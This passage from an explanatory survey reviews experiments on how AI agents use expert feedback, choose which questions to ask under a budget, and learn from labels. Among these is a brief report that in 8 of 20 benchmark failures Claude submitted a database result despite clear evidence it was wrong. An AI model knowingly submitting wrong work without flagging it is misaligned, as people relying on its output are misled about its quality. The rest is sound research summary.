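All the models still performed below the level they could have reached by using every correct explanation. On the mathematics competition, the best remained 15 to 25 percent below it. Jiang and colleagues had another model examine the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. In 63 to 100 percent of them, depending on the task, Claude had failed to apply clear, correct feedback. Neither the models' confidence nor their familiarity with the subject explained the failures. Preventing a model from repeating earlier wrong answers helped but did not eliminate the shortfall.

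Newer models have the same weakness, though the feedback they need depends on the task. Yen and colleagues gave five models tasks with a list of requirements, such as refusing a request for a particular reason. They then measured the share of requirements a model missed on its first attempt but met later.

| Feedback after a failed attempt | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| None; each attempt starts afresh | 36.5% |
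| Verdict only | 34.4% |
| Critique from a model that had not seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| Critique from a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

Both kinds of critique were written explanations, but only those from the critic with the requirements gave the models information they lacked. Critiques written without the requirements were no more useful than a bare verdict, and neither was better than starting again. On programming tasks, however, a bare verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success by 17 to 26 points compared with independent attempts, because the model could often work out on its own why its code had failed.

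The same pattern appears in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), which compared revisions made with and without a user's feedback. On its more natural examples, the feedback added less for the model that could fix more of the problems by itself. A large model fixed 70 percent of the problems without the feedback and 89 percent with it, while a small model fixed 26 percent without it and 53 percent with it.

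Yen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 842 revisions across four sets of tasks. It judged that 44 percent addressed all of the feedback, 34 percent addressed some of it and 22 percent addressed none. In one case, GPT-5.2 was playing an adviser on side jobs who had to decline other topics. After receiving feedback that it had answered an off-topic question about painting, it answered the question again in each later attempt and changed only the side job it recommended. Even revisions that addressed every point often failed, because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. An agent on a query budget should therefore check each revision against all the expert's earlier replies before asking another question.

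### Kind of feedback and amount of information

The comparisons differ in how well they isolate the kind of feedback from other influences.

| Comparison | Held equal | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques with or without scores (Ye and Benton) | Stories, critiques, training method | The score |
| Prose or labelled fields (Ray and Goyal) | Location, failed command, allowed commands | Format, plus a name for the failure |
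| With or without allowed commands (Ray and Goyal) | Format, games, number of attempts | Amount of information |
| Critic with or without the requirements (Yen and colleagues) | Written form, tasks | Amount of information |
| Edited text in a message or in place (Choi and colleagues) | Editing method | How the edit reaches the model |
| Critique or edited text (Choi and colleagues) | Source of the critique | Kind of feedback, plus extra work by a stronger model |
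| Scores or critiques (Ye and Benton) | Number of stories | Kind of feedback, amount of information, design of the grader |
| Verdicts or explanations (Jiang and colleagues) | Problems, number of attempts | Kind of feedback, amount of information |
| Labels with or without reasons (Dhaini and colleagues) | Number of examples | Kind of feedback, amount of information, the model's own reasoning |

The first five comparisons are reasonably well controlled, but none of them compares a label alone with an explanation. The comparisons that do so also vary how much information the learner receives. This is partly unavoidable, because an explanation that contained no more information than the label would be useless.

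An experiment can instead give each agent the same amount of expert time. With the hypothetical timings for a compliance officer, an agent that receives only labels should get 3.4 times as many replies as one that receives labels with explanations. A third agent could receive as many corrected drafts as the same time allows. A simulated expert could provide the replies, but the timings would have to come from people.

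## Experiments on which questions an agent should send

Most of the comparisons between labels, explanations and corrections varied the expert's reply on a fixed set of cases. Other experiments vary which questions reach the expert while keeping the kind of reply the same. An agent that works in many steps has to choose both which tasks to ask about and at which step to ask. In a 17-step task, one or two decisions may determine the result, so an expert who reviews every step would spend most of their time on steps that made no difference.

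### Eight attempts at one task

*SynAct* describes a way to find the decisions that matter without knowing the right answer:

1. The agent attempts each practice task eight times. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts, called rollouts, differ.
2. A program finds points at which several rollouts were in the same state and compares what each did next. (In the experiments, this meant that they had taken the same actions in the same order.)
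3. The program records how each rollout ended, such as the last database query the agent ran, without checking whether it was right.
4. It scores each decision by how strongly the choice of action is linked to the outcome.
5. It takes the best-scoring decision from each task, ranks the tasks by that score and sends the top B decisions to the expert.

The score is the mutual information between the action A and the outcome O:

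I(A; O) = H(O) − Σ (nₐ/N) H(O | A = a)

Here H is entropy in bits, N is the number of rollouts compared, and nₐ is the number that took action a. The first term measures how much the outcomes vary overall, and the sum measures how much they still vary among rollouts that took the same action. Only actions taken by at least two rollouts are included.

Suppose an agent must count the customers who bought something in March. Four of its rollouts use the orders table and four use the invoices table. This split is the same in every row below, so the entropy of the agent's actions is always 1 bit.

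| Answers using orders | Answers using invoices | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 212 four times | 187 four times | 1 bit |
| 212 four times | 212 four times | 0 bits |
| 212 twice, 187 twice | 187 twice, 140 twice | 0.5 bits |

An expert who says which table to use can change the result in the first row but not in the second. A rule that selected decisions by action entropy would rank the two equally.

A score based on success or failure instead of the outcome would be zero for every decision in a task that the agent always fails, and these are often the tasks where it most needs help. Suppose the right answer is 240, so all eight rollouts in the first row are wrong. The outcome score is still 1 bit, because the two tables lead to different wrong answers. When the model Qwen3-32B played a crafting game, 20 of the 49 decisions that the outcome score selected came from tasks that the model always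 failed.

Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate. An action that the agent takes a tenth of the time has a 19 percent chance of appearing at least twice. When action and outcome are unrelated, the score still averages 0.12 bits with two equally likely actions and two possible outcomes, and 0.35 bits with four outcomes. The method therefore uses scores only for ranking.

A more serious problem is that, for database tasks, the experiments told outcomes apart by comparing the text of the final queries, not their results. The theory requires the outcome to depend on where a rollout ended, not on the actions themselves. In the second row of the example, a query on orders and a query on invoices would count as different outcomes even though both return 212. The score would then be 1 bit instead of 0, no better than the entropy of the actions.

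### One rule and a check on its use

For each selected decision, the expert sees the goal, two actions that led to different outcomes, what followed each, and whether each succeeded. The expert reads all the selected decisions together, looks for recurring mistakes, and writes a rule of two to four lines, plus a sentence describing the mistake it should prevent.

Claude Opus 4.6 played the expert. Its rule for the agent in the crafting game was to check for the materials before crafting, work out the total quantities first, make intermediate items before the final one, and never repeat a command more than twice in a row. This rule raised Qwen3-32B's success rate by 14.2 points. The advice is sensible but requires no specialist knowledge, so the example gives little evidence of how well the method would transfer a company's private rules.

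The agent first attempts each new task without the rule. If it fails, the agent's own model reads the start of the attempt and judges whether it contains the mistake the expert described. If so, the agent tries once more with the rule in its prompt. Adding the rule to every database task without this check turned 32 to 36 correct answers into wrong ones. With the check, no correct answers became wrong, but only because the experiment ended each task as soon as the agent succeeded. In actual use, an agent often has no answer key to check whether it has succeeded.

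The second attempt may also have helped by itself, because the agent's unaided accuracy varied by 3.4 to 8.5 points between rounds of measurement. *SynAct* treats a retry without the rule as a repeat of the same failure, since the agent no longer chooses at random. In a fairer comparison, two other methods, which have the expert summarise whole attempts, also used the same check and second attempt. They gained 4.6 and 5.0 points across 12 settings, compared with 8.2 for the rules based on selected decisions. Better rules therefore seem to account for a little over three points of the gain.

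### Gains and expert tokens

The main experiment covered database queries, the crafting game, shell commands and retail customer service, with four small or medium-sized models on each. In each of ten rounds, the agent made new rollouts and the expert revised the rule. Accuracy rose in all 16 settings. The average gain was 8.3 points after one round and 11.7 points at the best round. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic because the best round was chosen using the test results.

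The table compares resource use for Qwen3-32B in the crafting game. ACE builds up a playbook of tactics. ReasoningBank stores lessons from past attempts and retrieves a few for each new task. Both used the same expert. All token counts are estimates.

| Method | Expert calls | Expert tokens | Agent tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 0 | 0 | – | 46.6% |
| ACE | 100 | 200,000 | 950,000 | 55.2% |
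| ReasoningBank | 50 | 150,000 | 950,000 | 56.9% |
| *SynAct*, one round | 1 | 10,000 | 7.6 million | 58.0% |
| *SynAct*, ten rounds | 10 | 100,000 | 76.2 million | 67.2% |

The first round gained 11.4 points with about 10,000 expert tokens, while ReasoningBank gained 10.3 points with 15 times as many. One task is worth 1.7 points in this test, so the two accuracies are effectively equal. The first round used eight times as many agent tokens as ReasoningBank, which is a good trade if the expert is much more expensive than the agent.

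Token and call counts are poor measures of a person's effort. The single call in the first round contained 49 decisions in about 27,000 characters, or roughly 4,500 words. A person would need about 20 minutes just to read it, and working out what the failures had in common would take longer.

### Four selection rules, two results

*SynAct* tested the selection rule by changing only how the program chose decisions, while keeping the rollouts, the expert and the check fixed. The comparison covered database queries and the crafting game, with one round of expert feedback.

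| Selection rule | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Link between action and outcome | 12.5 points |
| Random | 8.2 points |
| Link between action and success | 6.9 points |
| Entropy of the actions | 6.8 points |

The outcome score came first in all eight settings. Choosing the decisions on which the agent was most divided worked worse than choosing at random. The average for the success-based score leaves out one setting, where that score yielded too little evidence for the expert to write a rule. Counting that setting as a gain of zero would lower the average to about 6 points.

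A later comparison used the final version of the experiment and all 16 settings. After one round, the four rules gained between 6.6 and 7.6 points, with no reliable difference between them. Each was the best in some settings. On database queries, all four led the expert to write the same advice, because one type of mistake was so common that any sample of decisions contained it.

The earlier lead may be partly due to luck in what the expert wrote, which also affected Ye and Benton's grading rubrics. Each score is an average of three test runs, but the agent was trained only once per selection rule and setting. Advice from a weaker expert also helped less. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the advice, the gain on tasks where the agent used it fell from 8.8 to 4.9 points.

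Tests with only two rollouts per task add to the doubt, because the score can't be calculated from so few. It requires a decision where at least two rollouts took one action and at least two others took a different one. As expected, one such test produced no rule in any of ten rounds, but the reported gain in another averaged 7.6 points across six settings. If that gain is real, it can't have come from the score as defined.

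### One correction or seven more attempts

The same score can determine which tasks in progress go to the expert. The agent makes eight rollouts of a task and, if at least 60 percent reach the same answer, gives that answer. Of the remaining tasks, those with the highest scores go to the expert, who corrects the selected decision. The agent then has three attempts, the first of which uses the correction.

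*SynAct* compared one correction and three attempts with ten retries in which the agent reflected on its own mistakes. The correction and three attempts did better in 14 of 16 settings, so a correction was usually worth more than seven further retries. The paper reports an average advantage of 11.6 points, but its results for the individual settings average only 5.9, or 11.1 if the agent also uses the rule from training. Either figure overstates the benefit of the method as a whole, because the experiment kept any task that one of the eight rollouts had solved, and a real agent might not recognise the successful attempt.

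This result shows that expert knowledge helps, but not that the outcome score is a good way to decide where to place corrections. *SynAct* also tested a version that placed the same number of corrections using the entropy of the actions. The outcome score did better in seven settings, worse in eight and the same in one, and averaged 0.4 points higher. *SynAct* claims the best method in 15 of 16 settings, but that count also includes the version with the trained rule, which none of the rival methods had.

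A narrower test supports the outcome score. For three models on customer service, the expert corrected the same 138 failed tasks twice, once at the decision selected using the outcome score and once at the decision selected using the entropy of the agent's actions. The agent then solved 24 tasks with the outcome score and 14 with entropy. The outcome score led by only two, three and five tasks on the individual models, so its advantage is plausible but far from certain.

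### Noticing a gap in the instructions

In these experiments, a program outside the agent chose the questions. Many agents instead have a tool for contacting a person and must decide when to use it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this decision with 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. Human annotators changed each task so that three to five pieces of information were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" gave no time limit for "quick".

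The agent finds most gaps only after it starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent from the written request alone. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

A language model simulates the person who answers the agent's questions. It compares each question with a list of the information missing from the task and returns the stored answer if the question is specific enough. Otherwise it replies only that the question is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost always failed without asking and at least one usually succeeded when it had all the answers.

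There is no fixed query budget. Instead, the benchmark penalises wasted questions through a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent faces four gaps and asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different gap, its precision is 60 percent, its recall is 75 percent and its Ask-F1 is 67 percent. If it asked 50 questions to resolve the same three gaps, its precision would fall to 6 percent and its Ask-F1 to 11 percent.

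The table shows the original results, from April 2026. A model solved a task if at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Task and model | Solved with all answers given | Solved when it had to ask | Questions per task | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 59.2% | 44.5% |
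| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Programming, GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 34.6% | 29.9% |

The GPT models asked fewer questions than there were gaps, so they would have failed most tasks even with perfect questions. Gemini asked enough questions on database tasks, but nearly two thirds of them were irrelevant. In 8 of 20 database failures that involved pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information, Claude had clear evidence that its result was wrong but submitted it anyway, when it could have asked.

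The scores drop so far partly because every gap is essential. If an agent has a 61 percent chance of finding each of four gaps, independently, it finds all four in only 14 percent of attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is then 36 percent, close to Claude's actual result. Raising the chance for each gap to 80 percent would lift that success rate to 79 percent, so a moderate improvement in asking can raise the score a lot.

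Newer models score much higher. By early December 2026, the leaders in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking were Muse Wonder 1.0 with 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. GPT 6 Astra had 65.32 and Gemini 4 Argon 62.00. The newer Gemini 4 Carbon scored only 50.33, so later models are not always better. The scores are unlabelled but appear to be the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex have almost the same figures as in April. However, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 24 to 38.33 although the model did not change, so part of the general rise may come from changes to the test. The ranking also doesn't include how many questions the newer models needed.

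### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions, using 120 tasks of each type. The model received 0.3 points for a question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of each task, it received a bonus equal to the fraction of gaps it had found.

Under this reward, finding a new gap in a task with four gaps earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final bonus, or 0.55 in total. A question is therefore worth asking if its chance of finding a gap is above 15 percent. A company with busy experts would need a higher penalty to make the agent ask less often.

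Training improved precision, recall and the number of tasks solved on 30 new tasks of each type. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about programming, and vice versa. The database-trained model must therefore have learned something more general than which details database requests often leave out.

The skill may not carry over to ordinary work. Every gap in the benchmark matters, but many of the missing facts in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks had no effect on the best plan. A model trained to find every gap could waste an expert's time on such facts. The simulated person also answers every good question completely, which many of the people in Tang and colleagues' study did not do.

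### Giving the agent the odds

An agent must notice its uncertainty and also weigh it against the resources that asking would use. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a model can do this when it is given the relevant probabilities. The model got its information from document searches and software tests rather than human experts, but the trade-off is similar.

Their simplest test has three boxes, one containing a prize. The agent can choose a box immediately or check one first, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount γ. Suppose the probabilities are 70, 20 and 10 percent. With γ = 0.6, the agent should choose the likeliest box at once, since its expected reward is 0.7 and checking can't yield more than 0.6. With γ = 0.8, it should check, which has an expected reward of 0.75.

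Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94 percent of cases when it knew the probabilities and could reason before acting. The figure was 23 percent without the probabilities, which the best strategy depends on, and 20 percent when the model had them but could not reason first.

Real agents must estimate the probabilities, and their stated confidence can be badly wrong. On questions about obscure facts, the average gap between Qwen3-8B's confidence and its accuracy was 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues reduced the gap to 3 points with a simple adjustment learned from other questions. The agent then searched for a document when it was unsure and the penalty for searching was small, and otherwise tended to answer from memory. Its average reward rose slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

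In a coding task, the agent could run tests to learn a file's format or guess the format from the file's name. Reinforcement learning alone taught the agent to always run a test first, regardless of the cost. When a small separate model also estimated the likely formats, the trained agent varied its behaviour with the cost, and its reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. A fixed habit of asking can thus earn nearly the same average reward as a strategy that adapts to the cost, even though it is clearly wrong for some costs.

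### Handing over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that let an expert act in their place. The agents were not language models, and the tasks were mazes, video games and moving objects with a robot arm. At each step, a rule determined whether the agent or a simulated expert would act, and every step by the expert reduced the reward. The agent had practised only on easier or different versions of the tasks and had never worked with the expert.

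Danesh and colleagues used 19 environments to compare 23 methods for deciding when an agent should call an expert. Some called the expert when the agent's confidence was low, and others when the situation looked unfamiliar. One called the expert at random, with a probability tuned in a simulation of the test. No method was best in more than three environments, and random calling beat more sophisticated methods in several.

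The timing of help still mattered. As a benchmark, Danesh and colleagues trained a rule for when to get help on the test tasks with the expert present, which an agent could not normally do. In 10 of the 19 environments, this rule did substantially better than the best ordinary method. The ordinary rules used the wrong signals or were too simple. In 15 environments, a trained rule worked better when its inputs included the situation itself and not only the agent's internal signals, which suggests that the agent's uncertainty is an incomplete guide to when it needs help.

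### What separates the gains from the null results

Selection matters less when an expert draws one lesson from many cases. If an expert reviews 20 failures chosen at random, there is an 88 percent chance that the sample includes at least one failure from a cause responsible for 10 percent of all failures, but only an 18 percent chance for a cause responsible for 1 percent. A selection rule can therefore add little when common causes matter most, as in the later comparison in *SynAct*, but can help a great deal when the important cases are rare, as in Lewis and Gale's search for unusual news stories.

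When a reply applies only to the current task, replies on other tasks can't make up for a badly chosen question. If one step in 17 decides the result, an agent that picks a step at random to ask about will find the right one 6 percent of the time. HiL-Bench is harder still, because the agent has to come up with the question itself and learns nothing if it doesn't notice what information is missing.

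Random selection is also a stronger baseline in some experiments than the name suggests, as it was with Ye and Benton's stories. In *SynAct*, the random baseline chose among points where the agent's own rollouts had diverged, so much of the useful selection had already happened.

The null results support different conclusions. In the study by Danesh and colleagues, a much better rule existed and the usual methods failed to find it. The later comparison in *SynAct* had no known better rule to measure against, so it can't show whether any rule could have improved the results. ARIA's lead over uncertainty sampling at TikTok Pay is also hard to interpret, because ARIA may also have received richer replies.

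None of these experiments measured how long a person would take to answer the selected questions. In the more favourable comparison in *SynAct*, choosing decisions by the outcome score produced about 1.5 times the gain of choosing the same number at random. If the decisions chosen by score took a person 1.5 times as long to understand as the random ones, the two methods would produce the same gain per minute.

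## Experiments that vary the size of the budget

An agent usually learns less from its 500th question than from its fifth. The best selection rule and the number of labels that one explanation can replace may also change as the budget grows. An experiment with a single budget can't show these changes, so some researchers repeat their experiments at several budgets and plot performance against the number of questions.

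### Reading a budget curve

The slope of such a curve is the marginal return. When two methods share a plot, the vertical gap between them is the difference in performance at the same budget, and the horizontal gap is the number of questions the better method saves in reaching the same performance. Where the curves are nearly flat, a small vertical gap can correspond to a large horizontal one. If the weaker method needs another 1,000 questions to gain one point of accuracy, a method one point ahead saves 1,000 questions, even though its users would hardly notice the difference in accuracy.

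Some curves show performance as a percentage of the model's own best. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier for news topics in African languages needs 400 to 800 labels to reach 90 to 95 percent of its best performance. It also cites a large pretrained model that reached about 93 percent of its own best with ten examples per topic. The two models may differ in their best performance, so these percentages don't show which is more accurate. Results are noisiest at the smallest budgets, because a random sample of 25 labels can miss a topic altogether.

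The gains from extra labels level off at different points in different tasks. *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025) found no further improvement beyond 30 labels on 49 software-engineering datasets. But its learners were searching for a good option among many, which may take fewer labels than learning a rule.

### Three causes of flattening

Later questions may repeat earlier ones. Once a compliance officer has explained that watchlists often drop the second Spanish surname, asking about a dozen more Spanish customers teaches the agent almost nothing. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes a similar problem in fine-tuning, which better selection can fix: beyond a certain point, additional examples overlap with earlier ones or add noise, and can lower performance.

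The remaining errors may also take more queries to fix. Suppose that one rule would prevent 200 errors, another would prevent 50, and each of the next hundred would prevent two. An agent that learns the rules in this order never repeats a question and gets a useful reply every time, but the curve still flattens. Choosing questions better can't help, because the agent is already asking the best ones left.

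Finally, the agent may be unable to absorb more guidance through its prompt or knowledge store. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) gave agents different numbers of written guidelines, distilled from agents' past work rather than from experts. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8 percent of its tasks with no guidelines, 85.7 percent with 47 and 89.3 percent with all 191. A weaker model did best with about 29 guidelines, and did no better with all 199 than with a core set of 24. In *TAPS* (2025), a vision-language model did best when people labelled about 5 percent of the cases, and labelling 10 percent brought no further gain. The paper suggests that the model could keep only a limited number of examples, so new ones pushed out old ones too early. On stories, Ye and Benton's prompted graders levelled off far below their fine-tuned ones, which also suggests a limit in the prompt rather than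 in the feedback.

An experimenter can distinguish these causes by examining the questions the agent asked on the flat part of the curve. If the agent would have handled those cases correctly without asking, the questions repeat earlier ones. If each reply corrects the case it was about and few others, the remaining errors are rare or difficult. If the store already contains a rule that covers a case and the agent still gets it wrong, the agent is failing to absorb the guidance. Any of the three could explain the falling returns for ARIA at TikTok Pay.

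### Typical cases first, uncertain cases later

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, showed that small and large budgets can favour opposite selection rules. In their model, a share p of cases is easy and the rest are hard, and the learner studies each group separately. After m₁ labels on easy cases and m₂ on hard ones, its error is

p E(m₁) + (1 − p) E(αm₂)

where E falls as labels accumulate, and a small α means that hard cases need many more labels. In their example, E(m) = e⁻ᵐ, p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. The next label then reduces the error at a rate of 0.8e^(−m₁) if it goes to an easy case and 0.02e^(−0.1m₂) if it goes to a hard one.

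At the start, a label on an easy case is 40 times as valuable as one on a hard case, but this advantage shrinks quickly. If the learner has been choosing at random, the two are equally valuable after about 4.7 labels, and after that hard cases are the better choice. The switch comes this early only because the example assumes very fast learning. Hacohen and colleagues prove that such a switch occurs for a broad class of error curves.

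TypiClust is a selection rule based on this idea. It sorts unlabelled images into clusters of similar ones, using features learned without labels. It then takes the largest clusters that have no label yet and picks the image closest to its neighbours in each. With between one and ten labels per class in each round, TypiClust clearly beat random choice, while the uncertainty rules matched it or did worse. With large budgets, the order reversed.

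Uncertain cases aren't good first questions, even when the confidence estimates are accurate. A model with ten labels can hardly estimate its own uncertainty well, which could explain why the uncertainty rules fail early. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by taking the uncertainty scores from a second network trained on every label. Selecting the most uncertain images then worked even worse.

The switch from labelling typical cases to labelling uncertain ones comes earlier for a learner that starts with more knowledge. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) divides the learning curve into three phases. Typical cases work best in the first, cases spread widely across the data in the second, and uncertain cases in the third. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the phases changed at 6,700 and 37,900 labels.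 With features from a pretrained network, they changed at 700 and 11,000. The boundaries are approximate, and the number of phases is partly a choice, because five segments scored better than three on the paper's statistical criterion for every dataset.

A language model starts with far more knowledge than these networks, so an agent built on one might need only a few typical cases before uncertain ones become more useful. Some methods also avoid choosing a switching point. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) adapts a single rule to the budget and beat specialised rules on images with both small and large budgets. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) skips the early phase by first training on synthetic examples. Annotators then correct the model's output on selected cases.

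### Ten to sixty labelled paragraphs

*ALLabel* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest hint of a switch in a language model. GPT-4o had to find items such as solvents and reaction temperatures in paragraphs about chemistry and materials. For each paragraph, it read the three most similar examples from a pool labelled by experts. Chen and colleagues varied the pool size from 10 to 60. The table shows F1 scores on one of three datasets, with 696 paragraphs. Using all the other paragraphs as the pool gave an F1 score of 94.4.

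| Selection rule | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.2 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Diversity | 86.1 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| Uncertainty | 84.1 | 84.4 | 85.5 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 91.5 |
| ALLabel | 87.8 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 93.3 |

The diversity rule, which picks paragraphs unlike those already in the pool, led the uncertainty rule until the pool reached 60. On the other two datasets, the uncertainty rule overtook it at 50 and 30. This fits the expected order, at budgets hundreds of times smaller than those for CIFAR-100. However, the uncertainty rule ran only once per pool size, and its lead at the crossings was 0.1 to 1.1 points. The test of the theory is also only partial, because the diversity rule picks unusual paragraphs rather than typical ones.

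ALLabel chooses a fifth of the pool for diversity, three fifths for similarity to many other paragraphs, and the last fifth to help with the paragraphs that have the poorest matches in the pool so far. Leaving out the similarity stage lowered the score the most, from 93.3 to 90.2 with 60 labels. Typical paragraphs therefore remained valuable throughout this range of budgets.

With 35 labels, ALLabel scored within two points of what it would with the whole dataset labelled. The gains level off partly because of how GPT-4o used the examples. In a test on a fifth of the paragraphs, with five examples in the prompt, enlarging the pool from 15 to 20 examples lowered the average score by 1.4 points. Scores rose for six of the ten kinds of item and fell for four, because a new example that helped with one kind could displace one that had helped with another.

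Other recent tests disagree about how much selection helps a language model:

- In *ATGen* (2025), random choice needed labels for more than 12 percent of a set of trivia questions to match what the best rules achieved with 4 percent.
- *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found the largest benefit at around 150 labels. With larger budgets, random choice often caught up, and in one test it needed only 1,600 labels to reach 90 percent of full performance, fewer than any other rule.
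- *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit when training models of up to 7 billion parameters on preferences, and names the models' strong prior knowledge as one reason.

None of these three tests shows one type of rule replacing another as the budget grows.

### Ninety-six measurements at a time

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, studied whether a language model can make better use of a small budget by reflecting on detailed feedback. The labels come from a laboratory instead of an expert, and each one measures how well a protein works after one of its building blocks has changed. A small program learns to predict these measurements. It starts with 96, about as many as fit on one laboratory plate, and receives 96 more in each of six rounds, for a total of 672.

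Claude Opus 5 acted as a controller that could change the program's settings and the rule for choosing the next measurements. It worked under several conditions:

- **Full report.** In every round it saw the program's score with a margin of error, a breakdown of the errors, a check on the program's confidence, the history of changes, and a menu of allowed settings.
- **Score only.** It saw the menu and the score, without the rest of the report.
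- **No menu.** It saw the report but not the list of allowed values.
- **One call.** It saw the full report once, in the first round, and its settings then stayed fixed.
- **Settings only.** It saw the full report but had no say in which measurements came next.

The score came from measurements the program already had, each left out of training in turn. A change to the settings was kept only if it raised this score. The table shows results on separate test data from 36 existing experiments, averaged over the last four rounds. Ranking is a transformed correlation between the predicted and true order. The last column is the number of variants from the best tenth that appeared in the program's top 96 predictions, divided by the largest number that could have appeared there.

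| Controller | Choice of measurements | Ranking | Best variants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0.603 | 34.9% |
| Random changes | Changed at random | 0.597 | 35.9% |
| Full report | By the controller | 0.590 | 39.1% |
| Score only | By the controller | 0.590 | 40.3% |
| No menu | By the controller | 0.638 | 37.5% |
| One call | By the controller, once | 0.600 | 39.0% |
| Settings only | Random | 0.647 | 35.8% |
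| None | High or uncertain predictions | 0.589 | 38.3% |
| Settings only | High or uncertain predictions | 0.576 | 40.6% |

In the main planned comparison, the full controller ranked variants no better than random changes did. The detailed report had no detectable advantage over a bare score, nor did six rounds of feedback over a single round. Improvement was possible, since a later search with 672 random labels found better settings in 32 of the 36 experiments. A likely reason is that the report was computed from the same few hundred measurements and added no outside knowledge. Critiques without new information were similarly no better than verdicts in Yen and colleagues' experiment.

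The controller helped when it changed only the settings. With random measurements, this raised the ranking score by 0.043, equivalent to raising the ordinary correlation from roughly 0.54 to 0.57. Choosing variants with high or uncertain predictions found more of the best ones but made the overall ranking worse, so the right selection rule depended on the goal. The high ranking score without a menu is hard to interpret because the system rejected invalid values in 509 of 648 calls, and many intended changes never took effect.

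Zeng and Luo tested only one number of measurements per round. Detailed feedback might become useful with more labels, because the breakdown of errors would be less noisy, but these results can't show how many labels that would take.

### 530 human labels or 25,000 from a model

A language model can also supply the labels itself. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Human labels cost 8.3 cents each, while labels from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments, for two of the four classifiers.

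| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, chosen by uncertainty | $44 | 0.703 | 0.714 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | about $29 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

The large set of model labels beat all 3,800 human labels on three of the four classifiers, including ModernGBERT. On german-bert, adding more model labels lowered the score. The test set used human annotators' majority verdicts, which if anything favoured the human labels. No selection rule reliably beat random choice, perhaps because another model had already removed comments that weren't about immigration.

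The human annotators were crowdworkers, so the result doesn't show that a model can replace an expert. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tested models in three specialist fields, where they fell short of human experts. Newer models may do better, but they still have no access to a company's unwritten rules.

People had also done the most important work before GPT-5.2 labelled anything, by replacing a single overall judgement with two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Classifiers trained on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower with a single question. The costs in the table exclude this design work.

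When model labels are this cheap, an expert's time is better spent improving them than adding a few hundred more. If an expert earns $60 an hour and needs 85 seconds to label a case and explain the label, the reply costs $1.42, as much as about 1,250 labels from GPT-5.2. But if the explanation corrects a definition, the model can relabel the whole pool of comments for another $29.

Experts can also correct mistakes that models share. Both models that Hakimi and colleagues tested marked comments about border control as hostile far more often than people did, GPT-5.2 by 49 percentage points. Uncertainty sampling may miss such errors. Classifiers trained on the large set of GPT-5.2 labels had a confidence above 0.90 in 11 to 30 percent of their mistakes, compared with 2 to 14 percent for classifiers trained on human labels.

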